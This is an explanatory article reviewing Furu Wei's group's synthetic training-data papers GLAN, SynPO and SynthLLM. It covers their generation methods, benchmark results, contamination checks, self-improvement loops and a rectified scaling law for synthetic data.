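# Furu Wei's work on synthetic training data: GLAN, SynPO and SynthLLM

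## GLAN, February 2024: instruction data from a taxonomy of human knowledge

Synthetic data is training text written by a language model instead of a person. Developers want it because the supply of usable human text on the internet is shrinking. Microsoft Research calls this problem the "data wall" in *SynthLLM*, an article on the lab's own attempt to get past it. Furu Wei is the last-named author of three related papers on synthetic data. GLAN (February 2024) generates questions and answers from an outline of human knowledge. In SynPO (October 2024), a model builds training data out of its own answers. SynthLLM (March 2025) examines whether the gains from synthetic data follow a predictable curve.

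Wei is Chief Scientist of Microsoft Research Asia and leads its General Artificial Intelligence Group in Beijing, according to Microsoft Research's profile *Furu Wei*. Wei earlier led the research behind R-NET, a reading-comprehension system that passed the human score on a Stanford test, according to Innovators Under 35's *Furu Wei*. GLAN has 20 authors, from Microsoft and five universities, and lists Wei last, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher. Its claims are joint ones from a lab that Wei leads. Wei seems to have given no public interview about synthetic data, so this account of the work relies on the papers.

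All three papers start from the same procedure. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. When asked a question, it often fails to answer and may ramble or repeat itself. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), corrects this by training the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. When one model (the teacher) writes those pairs to train another (the student), the process is called distillation. In early 2024, the open question was where to get several million varied instructions.

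### Earlier methods and their seeds

One early approach was to turn existing research datasets into instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Jason Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) took 62 datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and trained a model of 137 billion parameters on the mixture. (Jason Wei and Furu Wei are different people.) The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples, on types of task that FLAN's training had left out. Two of the team's side experiments matter for GLAN. In the first, performance on unseen tasks kept rising as the team added more kinds of task, with no sign of levelling off, so variety seemed to help, though the stock of research datasets is finite. In the second, the same training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks.

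Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write its own training tasks. They wrote 175 seed tasks by hand. At each step, the program showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two generated in earlier rounds, and asked for new ones. A filter removed any instruction worded too much like an existing one. The team then trained GPT-3 on the resulting 52,445 instructions. Its score on a set of unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of a version that OpenAI had trained with human annotations. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and only 54% of the examples were correct in every part.

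Xu, Sun and colleagues introduced Evol-Instruct in *WizardLM* (2023). It has a model rewrite existing instructions step by step into harder ones. A human expert has to design the rewriting rules, and the rules don't transfer well to other kinds of tasks. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of demanding a more efficient algorithm, which makes a programming task harder but makes little sense in a chat.

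In *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, the GLAN paper, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that the seed data determines the range of what all of these methods produce. A model shown eight examples tends to write a ninth like them, and a rewritten coding question is still a coding question. This is plausible, though they support it more by argument than by measurement. Wang and colleagues had found that a fair number of their generated instructions shared little wording with the 175 seeds. But differences in wording are weak evidence of variety in subject matter, and nobody had shown that a pool of 175 tasks could lead a model to questions on dentistry or shipbuilding.

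### From taxonomy to ten million pairs

GLAN (Generalized Instruction-Tuning for Large Language Models) replaces the seed examples with a taxonomy modelled on how schools and universities divide up knowledge. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the fields of human knowledge and capabilities and to split them into sub-fields and disciplines. Human annotators then voted on which entries to keep, and removing a field also removed everything under it. This vote, the last human decision in the process, left 126 disciplines, from chemistry and theology to retail and the pulp and paper industry.

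For each discipline, the team prompted GPT-4 to act as an education expert and list the subjects a student should learn. They repeated the request ten times per discipline, with settings that encourage varied output, and got 100 to 200 subjects in each. They had GPT-4 write the list as free text, then used a second prompt to convert it into a structured format, because asking for both at once gave worse lists. Some subjects appeared in more than one discipline, such as calculus in physics and mathematics. The team kept these repeats because they thought repetition might reflect a subject's importance.

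GPT-4 then wrote a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts per session. For each question, the program randomly picked one or two sessions and up to five of their concepts. GPT-4 received these with the whole syllabus and wrote a homework question that assumed the student had learned everything up to that point in the course. Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the answers because it was fast and they judged its answers good enough. They describe no step for checking whether the answers were right, although Wang and colleagues had found many wrong outputs in their own sample.

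The variety comes from the random picking, and it is easy to count. A session with five concepts offers 5 single concepts, 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 sets of four and 1 set of five, or 31 combinations. Two such sessions hold ten concepts, from which one can draw 627 sets of two to five. Of these, 26 lie wholly inside one session and 26 wholly inside the other, so 575 draw on both. (The formula printed in the paper gives 601, because it removes only the sets taken wholly from the second session.) A syllabus of 20 sessions has 190 pairs of sessions, and the total is

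20 × 31 + 190 × 575 = 109,870 combinations.

Li and colleagues generated 10 million question-answer pairs across 126 disciplines with 100 to 200 subjects each. That is roughly 400 to 800 questions per syllabus, under 1% of the 110,000 combinations available, so the method could have generated many more. The number of distinct questions is smaller than the number of combinations, because many combinations share most of their concepts and GPT-4 can easily write much the same exercise for two of them.

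### What the training did to Mistral 7B

GLAN trained Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on the 10 million pairs for three epochs. The table gives its scores before and after training, in per cent, next to those of GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mistral 7B | GLAN | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 43.4 | 80.8 | 74.1 |
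| MATH | competition mathematics | 10.0 | 32.7 | 37.8 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | 28.0 | 48.8 | 72.6 |
| MBPP | basic programming | 50.2 | 57.6 | 70.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | mixed reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 60.7 | 70.1 |
| ARC-Easy | school science, multiple choice | 79.5 | 90.7 | 88.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | the same, harder questions | 53.9 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects, multiple choice | 62.3 | 62.9 | 70.0 |

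The gains in mathematics are large, and Li and colleagues got them without using the training problems that come with GSM8K and MATH. WizardMath, a version of Mistral 7B tuned for mathematics with such problems, scored only slightly higher, with 83.2 on GSM8K and 33.0 on MATH. The best result in the paper is that a general method nearly matched a specialized one. It also shows that the damage Jason Wei and colleagues saw in small models is not inevitable in models of this size.

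GLAN scored above GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and ARC-Easy, and below it on the other benchmarks. GLAN was trained on GPT-3.5's answers, but GPT-4 wrote the questions and the base model, Mistral, had its own prior training, which may explain how GLAN could score higher. Its lead on GSM8K was under seven points, and scores on word problems depend a good deal on how the tester phrases the prompt, so this is weak evidence that GLAN was better at math. On HumanEval, which tests programming, GPT-3.5 led by more than 20 points.

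MMLU comes closest to testing the broad academic knowledge that GLAN was built to provide, but training on 10 million homework questions raised the score by only 0.6 points. Science, technology and mathematics subjects rose from 52.0 to 60.1, while the humanities fell from 56.5 to 54.9, the social sciences from 73.3 to 71.8 and the remaining subjects from 70.1 to 68.6. Li and colleagues suggest that the style of the answers is the cause. GPT-3.5 reasons step by step by default, and the model trained on its answers learned to do the same, which helps with physics problems but may introduce errors when the task is to recall a fact.

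If they are right, GLAN mostly passed on a way of working through problems, and much less knowledge. About 20 of the 126 disciplines in its taxonomy belong to the humanities, but that coverage did not lead to better exam results. This pattern is relevant to the wider argument that student models copy a teacher model's style more than its ability, although the gains in mathematics are too large to dismiss as style.

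These scores date from early 2024, when GPT-4 already scored 92.0 on GSM8K and 95.4 on ARC-Easy in the same comparison. Leading models have since come close to the maximum score on every test in the table, and developers now use much harder tests to compare their systems. The scores are still useful for comparing a 7-billion-parameter model before and after a given treatment, but not for judging the leading models of 2026.

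### How far the scores can be trusted

Benchmark questions circulate online, so a model may have been trained on them. Li and colleagues removed any pair that contained a question from the benchmarks they used. They then compared the model's loss, which is higher for text the model finds less probable, on each benchmark's practice and test questions. A model trained on the practice questions should have lower loss on them than on the test questions. For GLAN, the difference was close to zero on all four benchmarks checked, between −0.03 and 0.02. For Orca 2, another Microsoft model, it was 0.13 on GSM8K, or 11.4% of its test loss.

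This is decent evidence that GLAN had not trained on the practice sets. It does not rule out a leak of both practice and test questions, since both losses would then fall and the difference would stay near zero. It also does not rule out contamination through the teacher models. GPT-4 may well have seen these benchmarks, and it could have written close variants of their questions with different names and numbers, which a search for the original questions would miss.

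In the same check, GLAN's losses were much higher than those of the other models, at 4.03 on the ARC-Challenge test questions against 2.02 to 2.39. Li and colleagues take this as a possible sign that their data is diverse and did not bias the model towards any benchmark's style. A simpler possible explanation, which they do not test, is that a model trained on long worked answers gives a low probability to the short ones in an answer key.

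Some of GLAN's 27-point rise on ARC-Challenge may well come from a change in scoring. Testers had mostly scored earlier models on ARC and MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the four options. GLAN instead wrote out an analysis and a choice in plain text, and Li and colleagues extracted the choice with rules from the Orca 2 paper. Orca 2 itself scored 78.4 on ARC-Challenge, while the other small models in their comparison scored between 46 and 55. This is weak evidence that the scoring method matters, because they also list Orca 2 among the models with task-specific training data. GLAN's MMLU score barely changed under the same switch, so free-text answers do not automatically raise a score.

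The evidence for GLAN on general instruction following is modest. IFEval tests this skill with about 500 prompts whose requirements a program can verify. On the strict count, GLAN met every requirement in 34.0% of prompts, compared with 32.0% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version and 53.8% for GPT-3.5.

Li and colleagues also built GLAN-Test, which has 50 held-out questions for each of the 126 disciplines. GPT-4 wrote the questions by the same procedure that had produced GLAN's training data, which gave GLAN an advantage. GPT-4 also marked the answers, comparing two models at a time and scoring each from 1 to 10. GLAN scored 0.43 points higher than Mistral's instruction-tuned version, 0.19 higher than the larger WizardLM-13B, and 0.55 lower than GPT-4. Despite GLAN's advantage, its leads were small, and WizardLM scored higher in more than 40 disciplines, including radiology and American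 history. GLAN's clear lead was in mathematics, logic and the physical sciences, as on the public benchmarks.

The 2024 paper's biggest gap is that it does not isolate the effect of the taxonomy. GLAN differs from Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct in its taxonomy, but also in its teacher models and the quantity of its data. To show that the taxonomy matters, one would have to train Mistral 7B on 10 million pairs that the same GPT models had generated from seed examples, and compare the results with GLAN's. Without that experiment, the results show that a very large set of GPT-written homework makes a small model much better at mathematics and science questions, but not how much the taxonomy contributed.

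The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 with a more cautious abstract. In this version, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) added that the method may inherit biases or inaccuracies from the models that write the data, and that they had evaluated it mainly on exam-style benchmarks. They left broader tests and control of data quality to future work.

### Release and reuse

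The 10 million pairs do not seem to be public. The 2024 paper announces no release of data, code or model. After Microsoft opened a folder named GLAN on GitHub, a reader asked there whether and when the code would appear. Microsoft Research's *Orca-AgentInstruct*, by another team, describes a different synthetic set of 25 million pairs, of which 1 million are public. Wei's group reused GLAN's syllabi to find web documents for SynthLLM.

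Outsiders can at least rebuild the method using Microsoft Azure's *GLAN (Generalized Instruction Tuning)*, an open implementation that a separate Microsoft team wrote from the paper. It uses GPT-4o by default to write both questions and answers. A companion guide, Microsoft Azure's *Lab 1. Generate Synthetic QnAs from Real-world Data*, recommends GLAN to customers who have no suitable source material of their own.

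The largest public dataset in this style is probably the Korean one described in *GLAN-QnA-KR* (Kim, 2026). It has 303,581 question-answer pairs, all written by a smaller Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-MoE, and offers some outside evidence on variety. Kim found one exact duplicate among the questions and no near-duplicates in a random sample of 5,000. That sample is small for finding near-duplicates, because a pair shows up only if both questions are in it. The full set would need about 3,700 near-duplicate pairs for a sample of this size to include one on average.

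Kim also points out that the taxonomy's list of disciplines leans towards Western academic life, so the most frequent subject in this Korean dataset is "Grant Writing and Fundraising", while Korean history, law and literature get too little space. GLAN uses no seed examples, so the list of disciplines determines what the data covers. Kim reports no controlled training run, so it is unknown whether the Korean data improves a model.

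## SynPO, October 2024: preference data a model makes from its own answers

Eight months after GLAN, which relied on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for its data, Wei's group published SynPO (Synthetic Preference Optimization), a method in which the model being trained writes most of the data. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*. The first author, Qingxiu Dong of Peking University, did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research.

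### Preference pairs and their cost

A preference pair has two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, whereas instruction tuning uses one good answer to each question. Preference optimization trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This method suits qualities that are easier to recognize than to define, such as clarity or completeness.

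People can pick the better answer in each pair, but they have to read two answers, often long ones, for each of many thousands of prompts. A stronger model can do this instead. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset, GPT-4 rated various models' answers to 61,000 instructions. Using a stronger model still costs money, and someone has to collect the prompts. A fixed set of pairs also becomes less useful as the model being trained improves, because it stops making the mistakes in the rejected answers.

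A third option is for the model to judge its own answers. In Self-Rewarding, a method from earlier in 2024, a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains on the best and worst. In their conference poster, Dong and colleagues object that this gives weak models too little variety and guidance. A weak model's best answer may still be poor, and a score doesn't show what a better answer would look like.

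### One round of SynPO

Dong and colleagues started from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both instruction-tuned on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 conversations generated with GPT-3.5. They also prepared 18,000 seed examples, each an UltraFeedback prompt with an answer by GPT-4 Turbo.

SynPO first trains a copy of the model as a prompt generator. For each seed prompt, a program picks two of its keywords and adds a third from an unrelated prompt. The copy learns to write the seed prompt and its answer from these three words. The unrelated word teaches it to ignore keywords that don't fit. GPT-4 Turbo rated the resulting prompts at 8.99 out of 10, compared with 7.92 when the team left that word out. The program then draws three keywords at a time from paragraphs of web text, and the generator turns them into about 50,000 new prompts per round. As in GLAN, the variety comes from the number of possible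 combinations. In a sample of 1,000, the prompts were less alike than those of UltraFeedback, UltraChat or Self-Instruct.

The second step is to train another copy of the initial model as a response improver. The current model answers the seed prompts, and the improver learns to turn each answer into GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same prompt. The team leaves out seeds where GPT-4 Turbo's answer isn't clearly better, so that the improver doesn't learn to make answers worse. The current model then answers the new prompts, and the improver rewrites those answers.

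The rewritten answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is the initial model's answer to the same prompt, before any SynPO training. A scoring model compares the two, and SynPO keeps only pairs with a clear gap. It also drops text that is more than half repetition, to guard against model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained on other models' output.

Each round adds 10,000 pairs to a pool. The team then trains the initial model on the whole pool and uses the result as the current model for the next round.

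### The loss function

For this last step SynPO uses an existing method called SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization). Let *c* be the model's average log-probability per token for the chosen answer and *r* the same for the rejected answer. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β(*c* − *r*) − γ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The constant γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should lead, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. Averaging per token matters because a long answer has a lower total probability than a short one just because it has more tokens. Dong and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign, and minimizing that version would make the chosen answer less likely. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) include the sign in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*.

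If β = 2 and γ = 1, and the model gives the chosen answer an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the rejected answer −1.1, the term in brackets is 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. σ of that is 0.40, and the loss is about 0.91. The chosen answer is already more likely, but by less than the required margin. If training moves the two values to −0.6 and −1.3, the term rises to 0.4 and the loss falls to about 0.51. In the experiments, the team set γ to 1.6 and searched for the best β between 2 and 12.

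### Results after four rounds

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts and uses an older GPT-4 as the baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent, with length-controlled rates for AlpacaEval.

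| Training | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 6.6 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| SynPO, round 1 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| SynPO, round 2 | 25.7 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| SynPO, round 3 | 31.7 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 32.5 |
| SynPO, round 4 | 34.0 | 22.8 | 32.1 | 31.4 |
| Self-Rewarding, round 4 | 26.1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
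| UltraFeedback pairs | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.0 | 23.2 |

These are large gains, and SynPO's lead over Self-Rewarding on AlpacaEval is too wide to be chance. The comparison is also fair to Self-Rewarding, since the team gave it the same 18,000 seeds plus 16,000 examples of GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. Both models peaked in round three on Arena-Hard, but the drop afterwards of about one point is within sampling error for 500 prompts.

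On AlpacaEval, the final Mistral model came close to the first GPT-4, which scored 35.3, but this doesn't show that it had GPT-4's abilities. On MMLU, the exam benchmark where GLAN barely changed the scores, Mistral stayed at 58.8 and Llama 3 at 63.8. On the word problems of GSM8K, Llama 3 rose from 51.9 to 55.7, while Mistral fell from 34.7 to 25.3 in round three and ended at 31.1. Dong and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to its scoring model, which had only 0.4 billion parameters and probably let through more wrong answers than the 8-billion-parameter one they used for Llama 3.

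They also report that the average over six standard benchmarks rose by 3.2 points for Mistral and 5.0 for Llama 3. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, accounts for 82% of Mistral's total gain and 61% of Llama 3's. The team's explanation is that preference training rewards truthful answers, and that SimPO is known to raise this score.

Leaked test questions are another possibility. In the conference version of the paper, Dong and colleagues (2025) list TruthfulQA among the sources of UltraFeedback, from which they drew their seeds. They checked for leaks by looking for shared runs of 13 words. The check flagged 0.12% of TruthfulQA, and the same 0.12% when they ran it on the whole of UltraFeedback. It found almost no TruthfulQA in a dataset partly built from it, probably because many of the questions are shorter than 13 words, so it can't rule out a leak.

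### How much of the boost is the model's own

SynPO has only 18,000 seed answers, compared with GLAN's 10 million pairs, but they matter in every round. Both the prompt generator and the improver are trained on them, so Dong and colleagues' description of the seeds as data for "validation" fits only the final training step, which uses only synthetic pairs. In one baseline without the improver, the model wrote five answers to each self-generated prompt, and the same scoring models picked the best and the worst as a pair. After four rounds, this method reached only 11.6 for Mistral and 14.2 for Llama 3 on AlpacaEval, so most of SynPO's gain depends on the improver, the component that learned directly from GPT-4 Turbo.

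GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. If it gives higher scores to answers in its own style, a model trained towards that style will score higher without being more useful. Dong and colleagues report no comparisons judged by humans or by another company's model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

SynPO also relies on an outside scoring model. Dong and colleagues write that they used "Llama3 itself" for Llama 3, but the model they name is ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that another group built on Llama 3. Yin and colleagues, who tested it in their own work, call it external. Reward models learn from ratings or comparisons by people or other models, so such judgments influence SynPO through the scorer. Dong and colleagues don't describe ArmoRM's training data, so it is unclear from their paper whether GPT-4 supplied some of those judgments too.

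The most informative experiment trains Llama 3 on the seed data alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 18,000 answers brought the model to 20.1 on AlpacaEval. The team then applied preference optimization, with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as chosen and the fine-tuned model's answers as rejected, which raised the score to 24.6. SynPO's four rounds reached 32.1. Training on the seeds alone therefore gives 19.2 of the 26.7 points that SynPO gained, or 72%. The 24.6 is also close to Self-Rewarding's 24.8, which suggests that much of that method's score came from the seeds too.

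Dong and colleagues base their case for SynPO on the other 7.5 points. They argue that 18,000 examples run out, and in their test a second pass over the seed pairs lowered the score from 24.6 to 22.4. The prompt generator can keep producing new prompts, and the improver can apply what it learned from the seeds to all of them. The results support this, so a developer who can afford only a limited number of GPT-4 answers would gain more by using them in SynPO than by training on them directly.

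It is less clear that the rounds themselves matter. Every round restarts from the initial model and adds 10,000 pairs, so the fourth has four times as much data as the first. Much of the improvement from round to round may reflect the amount of data. In a separate test of prompt sources, a single round on 20,000 of SynPO's prompts raised Llama 3's score to 24.3, slightly higher than its score after two rounds in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain why this is so far above the 10.6 it reached after one round in the main experiment. A single round with 40,000 pairs would have tested whether the amount of data accounts for the improvement.

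The prompts seem to matter less than one might expect from their variety. In the same test, UltraFeedback's prompts led to a score of 23.8 and prompts from Self-Instruct led to 21.7.

### Why self-improvement loops stall

SynPO was still improving on AlpacaEval after four rounds, though more slowly. Other loops stop improving much sooner. In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) studied SPIN, a method that always treats the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's own as rejected. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.7 on six benchmarks before SPIN, 59.6 after the first round and 58.6 after the third.

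They found two causes. About 30% of the model's answers were at least as good as the dataset's, so SPIN was training the model away from good answers. The model's output also hardly changed from one round to the next, which left little new to learn. To fix this, they had GPT-4o-mini decide which answer was better, and added trainable noise that made the two answers harder to tell apart. With these changes, the average rose to 61.2 over three further rounds. But using GPT-4o-mini again means relying on outside help, and its judgments are questionable. In one case it preferred an invented childhood memory of a planetarium to the dataset's answer, which truthfully stated that the model can't have such experiences.

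Self-Rewarding has a different weakness, which is that the model's worst answers improve along with its best ones. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that, on Llama 3.1 8B, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over four rounds. When two answers are nearly the same, the pushes towards one and away from the other cancel out, and the model stops learning. Their solution includes taking rejected answers from the initial model. SynPO had done this ten months earlier, which may help explain why it kept improving for longer than other loops.

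### Loops without outside help

Two teams in 2025 removed the stronger model. In *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B Instruct write 75,000 maths problems, answer each five times and train on the most common answer. Its GSM8K score rose from 75.8 to 77.6 with five worked examples in the prompt, and from 34.5 to 63.3 with none.

The large second gain came mostly from making an existing ability easier to bring out, since the untrained model had already scored 75.8 when it saw examples. The majority vote was necessary, because training without it lowered the five-example score to 73.0, below its starting point. Gains levelled off beyond 75,000 problems, and the team tested only mathematics.

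Yin and colleagues did the same for general chat. Their model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, takes on personas from a public collection, writes a prompt for each, answers it twice and picks the better answer. They then train the model on these pairs with SimPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 51.1% to 69.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and other judge models also preferred the trained version. GPT-4 had no part in making this data, so its bias toward its own style can't fully explain gains of this kind, including SynPO's.

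The choice of judge during training mattered more than which model wrote the answers. The raw win rate was 39% before training. It rose to 74% when Gemma picked the winners itself and to 41% when ArmoRM, SynPO's scorer for Llama 3, picked them, but fell to 34% when Llama 3 8B did. Most of the benefit came from the first 10,000 pairs. As with SynPO, training did not increase the model's knowledge. Gemma's MMLU score went from 72.3 to 72.0 and its GSM8K score from 82.3 to 80.3.

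Both teams started from models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so "without outside help" applies only to the last stage of training. *The Self-Improvement Paradox* acknowledges that its method is untested on base models.

The theory behind these results is that a loop can't add information the model lacks, as *Self-Improvement in Language Models* points out, but it can still help because models are often better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. The model's ability to judge answers then limits how much it can improve. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) identifies this ability as the common bottleneck of such methods.

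*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures that limit with logic puzzles that each have one provable solution. It compares models trained on their own verdicts with models trained on correct ones. Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0% of the puzzles at first, 44.1% after three rounds of judging itself, and 53.3% with correct verdicts. A 1-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from judging itself. A 12-billion-parameter model that could also criticize and revise its answers reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% achieved with correct verdicts. On the hardest puzzles, three self-judged rounds raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 10.3% to 19.7%, while one self-judged round followed by one with correct verdicts raised it to 30.2%.

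## SynthLLM, March 2025: how gains grow with the amount of synthetic data

GLAN and SynPO showed that a given set of synthetic data improved a model, but not how much ten times as much data would add. Developers need to know this if they want synthetic data to make up for the shrinking supply of human text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock.

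The leading labs' computing budgets already exceed the supply of unique high-quality text, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). Developers can train on the same text up to four times with almost no loss in quality, but the returns fall off quickly after about 40 passes.

SynthLLM, the third of these papers from Wei's group, tests whether synthetic data follows a scaling law. In ordinary training, a model's error falls along a smooth curve as the amount of data grows. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this curve, and it lets developers estimate the benefit of more data before they pay for it.

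### Questions from web documents

SynthLLM bases its questions on web pages written by people, so far only about mathematics, whereas GLAN based them on GPT-4's own outline of each subject. To find suitable pages, the team trained a classifier, at first on text generated from GLAN's syllabi, and collected about 520,000 documents. The team also replaced GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mistral Large writes the questions, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, Alibaba's mathematics model, writes the answers.

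SynthLLM uses three question generators. The first prompts Mistral Large to extract any questions in a single document and write new ones inspired by the text. Five questions per document should give 2.6 million, but removing duplicates left only 2.3 million.

In the second generator, Mistral Large first lists the document's topics and key concepts, such as "arc length of a curve". It then picks two or three concepts at random and writes a question that combines them, with the document as reference. GLAN draws concepts from a syllabus in the same way, but here each list comes from a real text. The second generator produced 2.6 million questions, and questions from the same document were less alike than the first generator's.

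The third generator combines concepts from different documents. The team built graphs that link two concepts if they appear in the same document. Each graph covers a subset of the documents and has about 32,000 topics and 200,000 concepts. To select a combination, a program starts at a topic, takes one or two random steps to related topics, one step to a concept, and three or four more steps between concepts. It then finds the two documents whose concepts overlap most with this combination, and Mistral Large writes questions from the combination and both documents. This produced another 2.6 million questions.

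### The random walk and its origin in MathScale

The formula for the random steps looks more complicated than it is. The weight of a link is the logarithm of *n*, the number of documents that contain both concepts. (A tiny constant added to *n* makes no practical difference.) The probability of moving from concept *u* to concept *v* is

p(*u*, *v*) = e^(log *n*(*u*, *v*)) / Σ e^(log *n*(*u*, *w*)),

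where the sum runs over all neighbours *w* of *u*. The exponential cancels the logarithm, so the program simply picks a neighbour in proportion to how often the two concepts appear together. If "derivative" shares 8 documents with "tangent line", 4 with "limit" and 4 with "chain rule", the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. The walk therefore favours combinations that are already common on the web. It can reach an unusual pair only through several steps.

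*MathScale* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which also lists Wei last, used the same graph design a year before SynthLLM, with the same three kinds of link, the same logarithmic weights and almost the same walk. The SynthLLM paper cites MathScale in its introduction and for a benchmark, but not where it describes the graph. SynthLLM's addition is the source material. Tang and colleagues had extracted about 2,000 topics and 9,000 finer concepts from some 20,000 existing mathematics questions, and used GPT-3.5 to write the new questions and answers.

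One of their experiments suggests why a larger stock of concepts is useful. With the number of training examples held at 25,000, removing half of the finer concepts lowered the average score from 14.5 to 13.2, while removing half of the seed questions lowered it only to 14.0. They also found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, up to two million examples, which was some evidence of a regular curve before SynthLLM.

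### Unchecked answers

SynthLLM does not check whether its answers are correct. The team left this to future work because early results were satisfactory without it. Some of the answers must be wrong, since Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the model that writes them, scores 85.9% on the competition problems of MATH, according to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024). A question that Mistral Large invented may also have no valid answer.

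There is some evidence that wrong answers in the training data matter less than one would expect. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 check 5,000 of GPT-3.5's solutions and replace the 26% that it judged wrong. The trained model's average score fell from 11.5 to 11.1. This is a weak test because there was so little data and the scores were so low. But a later study, *When Does Generating More Help?* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), also found no consistent advantage in filtering for correctness when it trained models on mathematics and physics answers. By contrast, in *The Self-Improvement Paradox*'s self-training loop, training without a majority vote made the model worse. One possible reason for the difference is that a strong teacher's wrong answers still contain many useful steps, while a model that trains on its own mistakes only reinforces them.

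### The rectified scaling law

SynthLLM's formula comes from Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*. They fine-tuned 30 models on up to 1.6 million examples and noticed that the error fell slowly at first and faster later. The usual formula for pre-training can't produce this shape. They proposed

L(*D*) = *B* / (*D*ₗ + *D*^β) + *E*.

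*L*(*D*) is the error after fine-tuning on an amount of data *D*, and *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. *D*ₗ, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model already knew about the task from pre-training. Adding data has little effect while *D*^β is small compared with *D*ₗ. β determines how quickly additional data takes effect, and *B* scales the error that training can remove.

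If *E* = 12, *B* = 80, *D*ₗ = 1.1 and β = 0.35, the error without fine-tuning is 80 / 1.1 + 12 = 84.7%. One unit of data brings it down to 50.1%, and 32 units to 29.9%. The error keeps falling towards 12% without reaching it, so the curve has no peak and no exact point at which it levels off.

Lin and colleagues measured loss, whereas the SynthLLM team measured the share of MATH problems that the model gets wrong. *E* is therefore the share that a model would still get wrong after unlimited training on this kind of data.

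### Results up to 4.5 billion tokens

The team trained Llama base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on seven dataset sizes. The largest dataset had 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to at most six of these sizes and tested it on the rest. The fitted curves predicted the error well when the data doubled. On the 3B model, they also tried the formula without *D*ₗ, which fitted poorly.

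The table gives percentage scores for two of the sizes. The average covers MATH and five other mathematics benchmarks. OpenMathInstruct-2 is a synthetic dataset made with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The Instruct models are Meta's own tuned versions.

| Model | Synthetic examples | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthLLM 1B | 3.2 million | 32.9 | 24.8 |
| SynthLLM 1B | 7.4 million | 37.4 | 27.4 |
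| SynthLLM 3B | 3.2 million | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| SynthLLM 3B | 7.4 million | 60.0 | 45.8 |
| SynthLLM 8B | 3.2 million | 66.1 | 51.9 |
| SynthLLM 8B | 7.4 million | 71.3 | 54.9 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 8B | 14 million | 67.5 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | – | 48.9 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | 66.1 | 54.2 |

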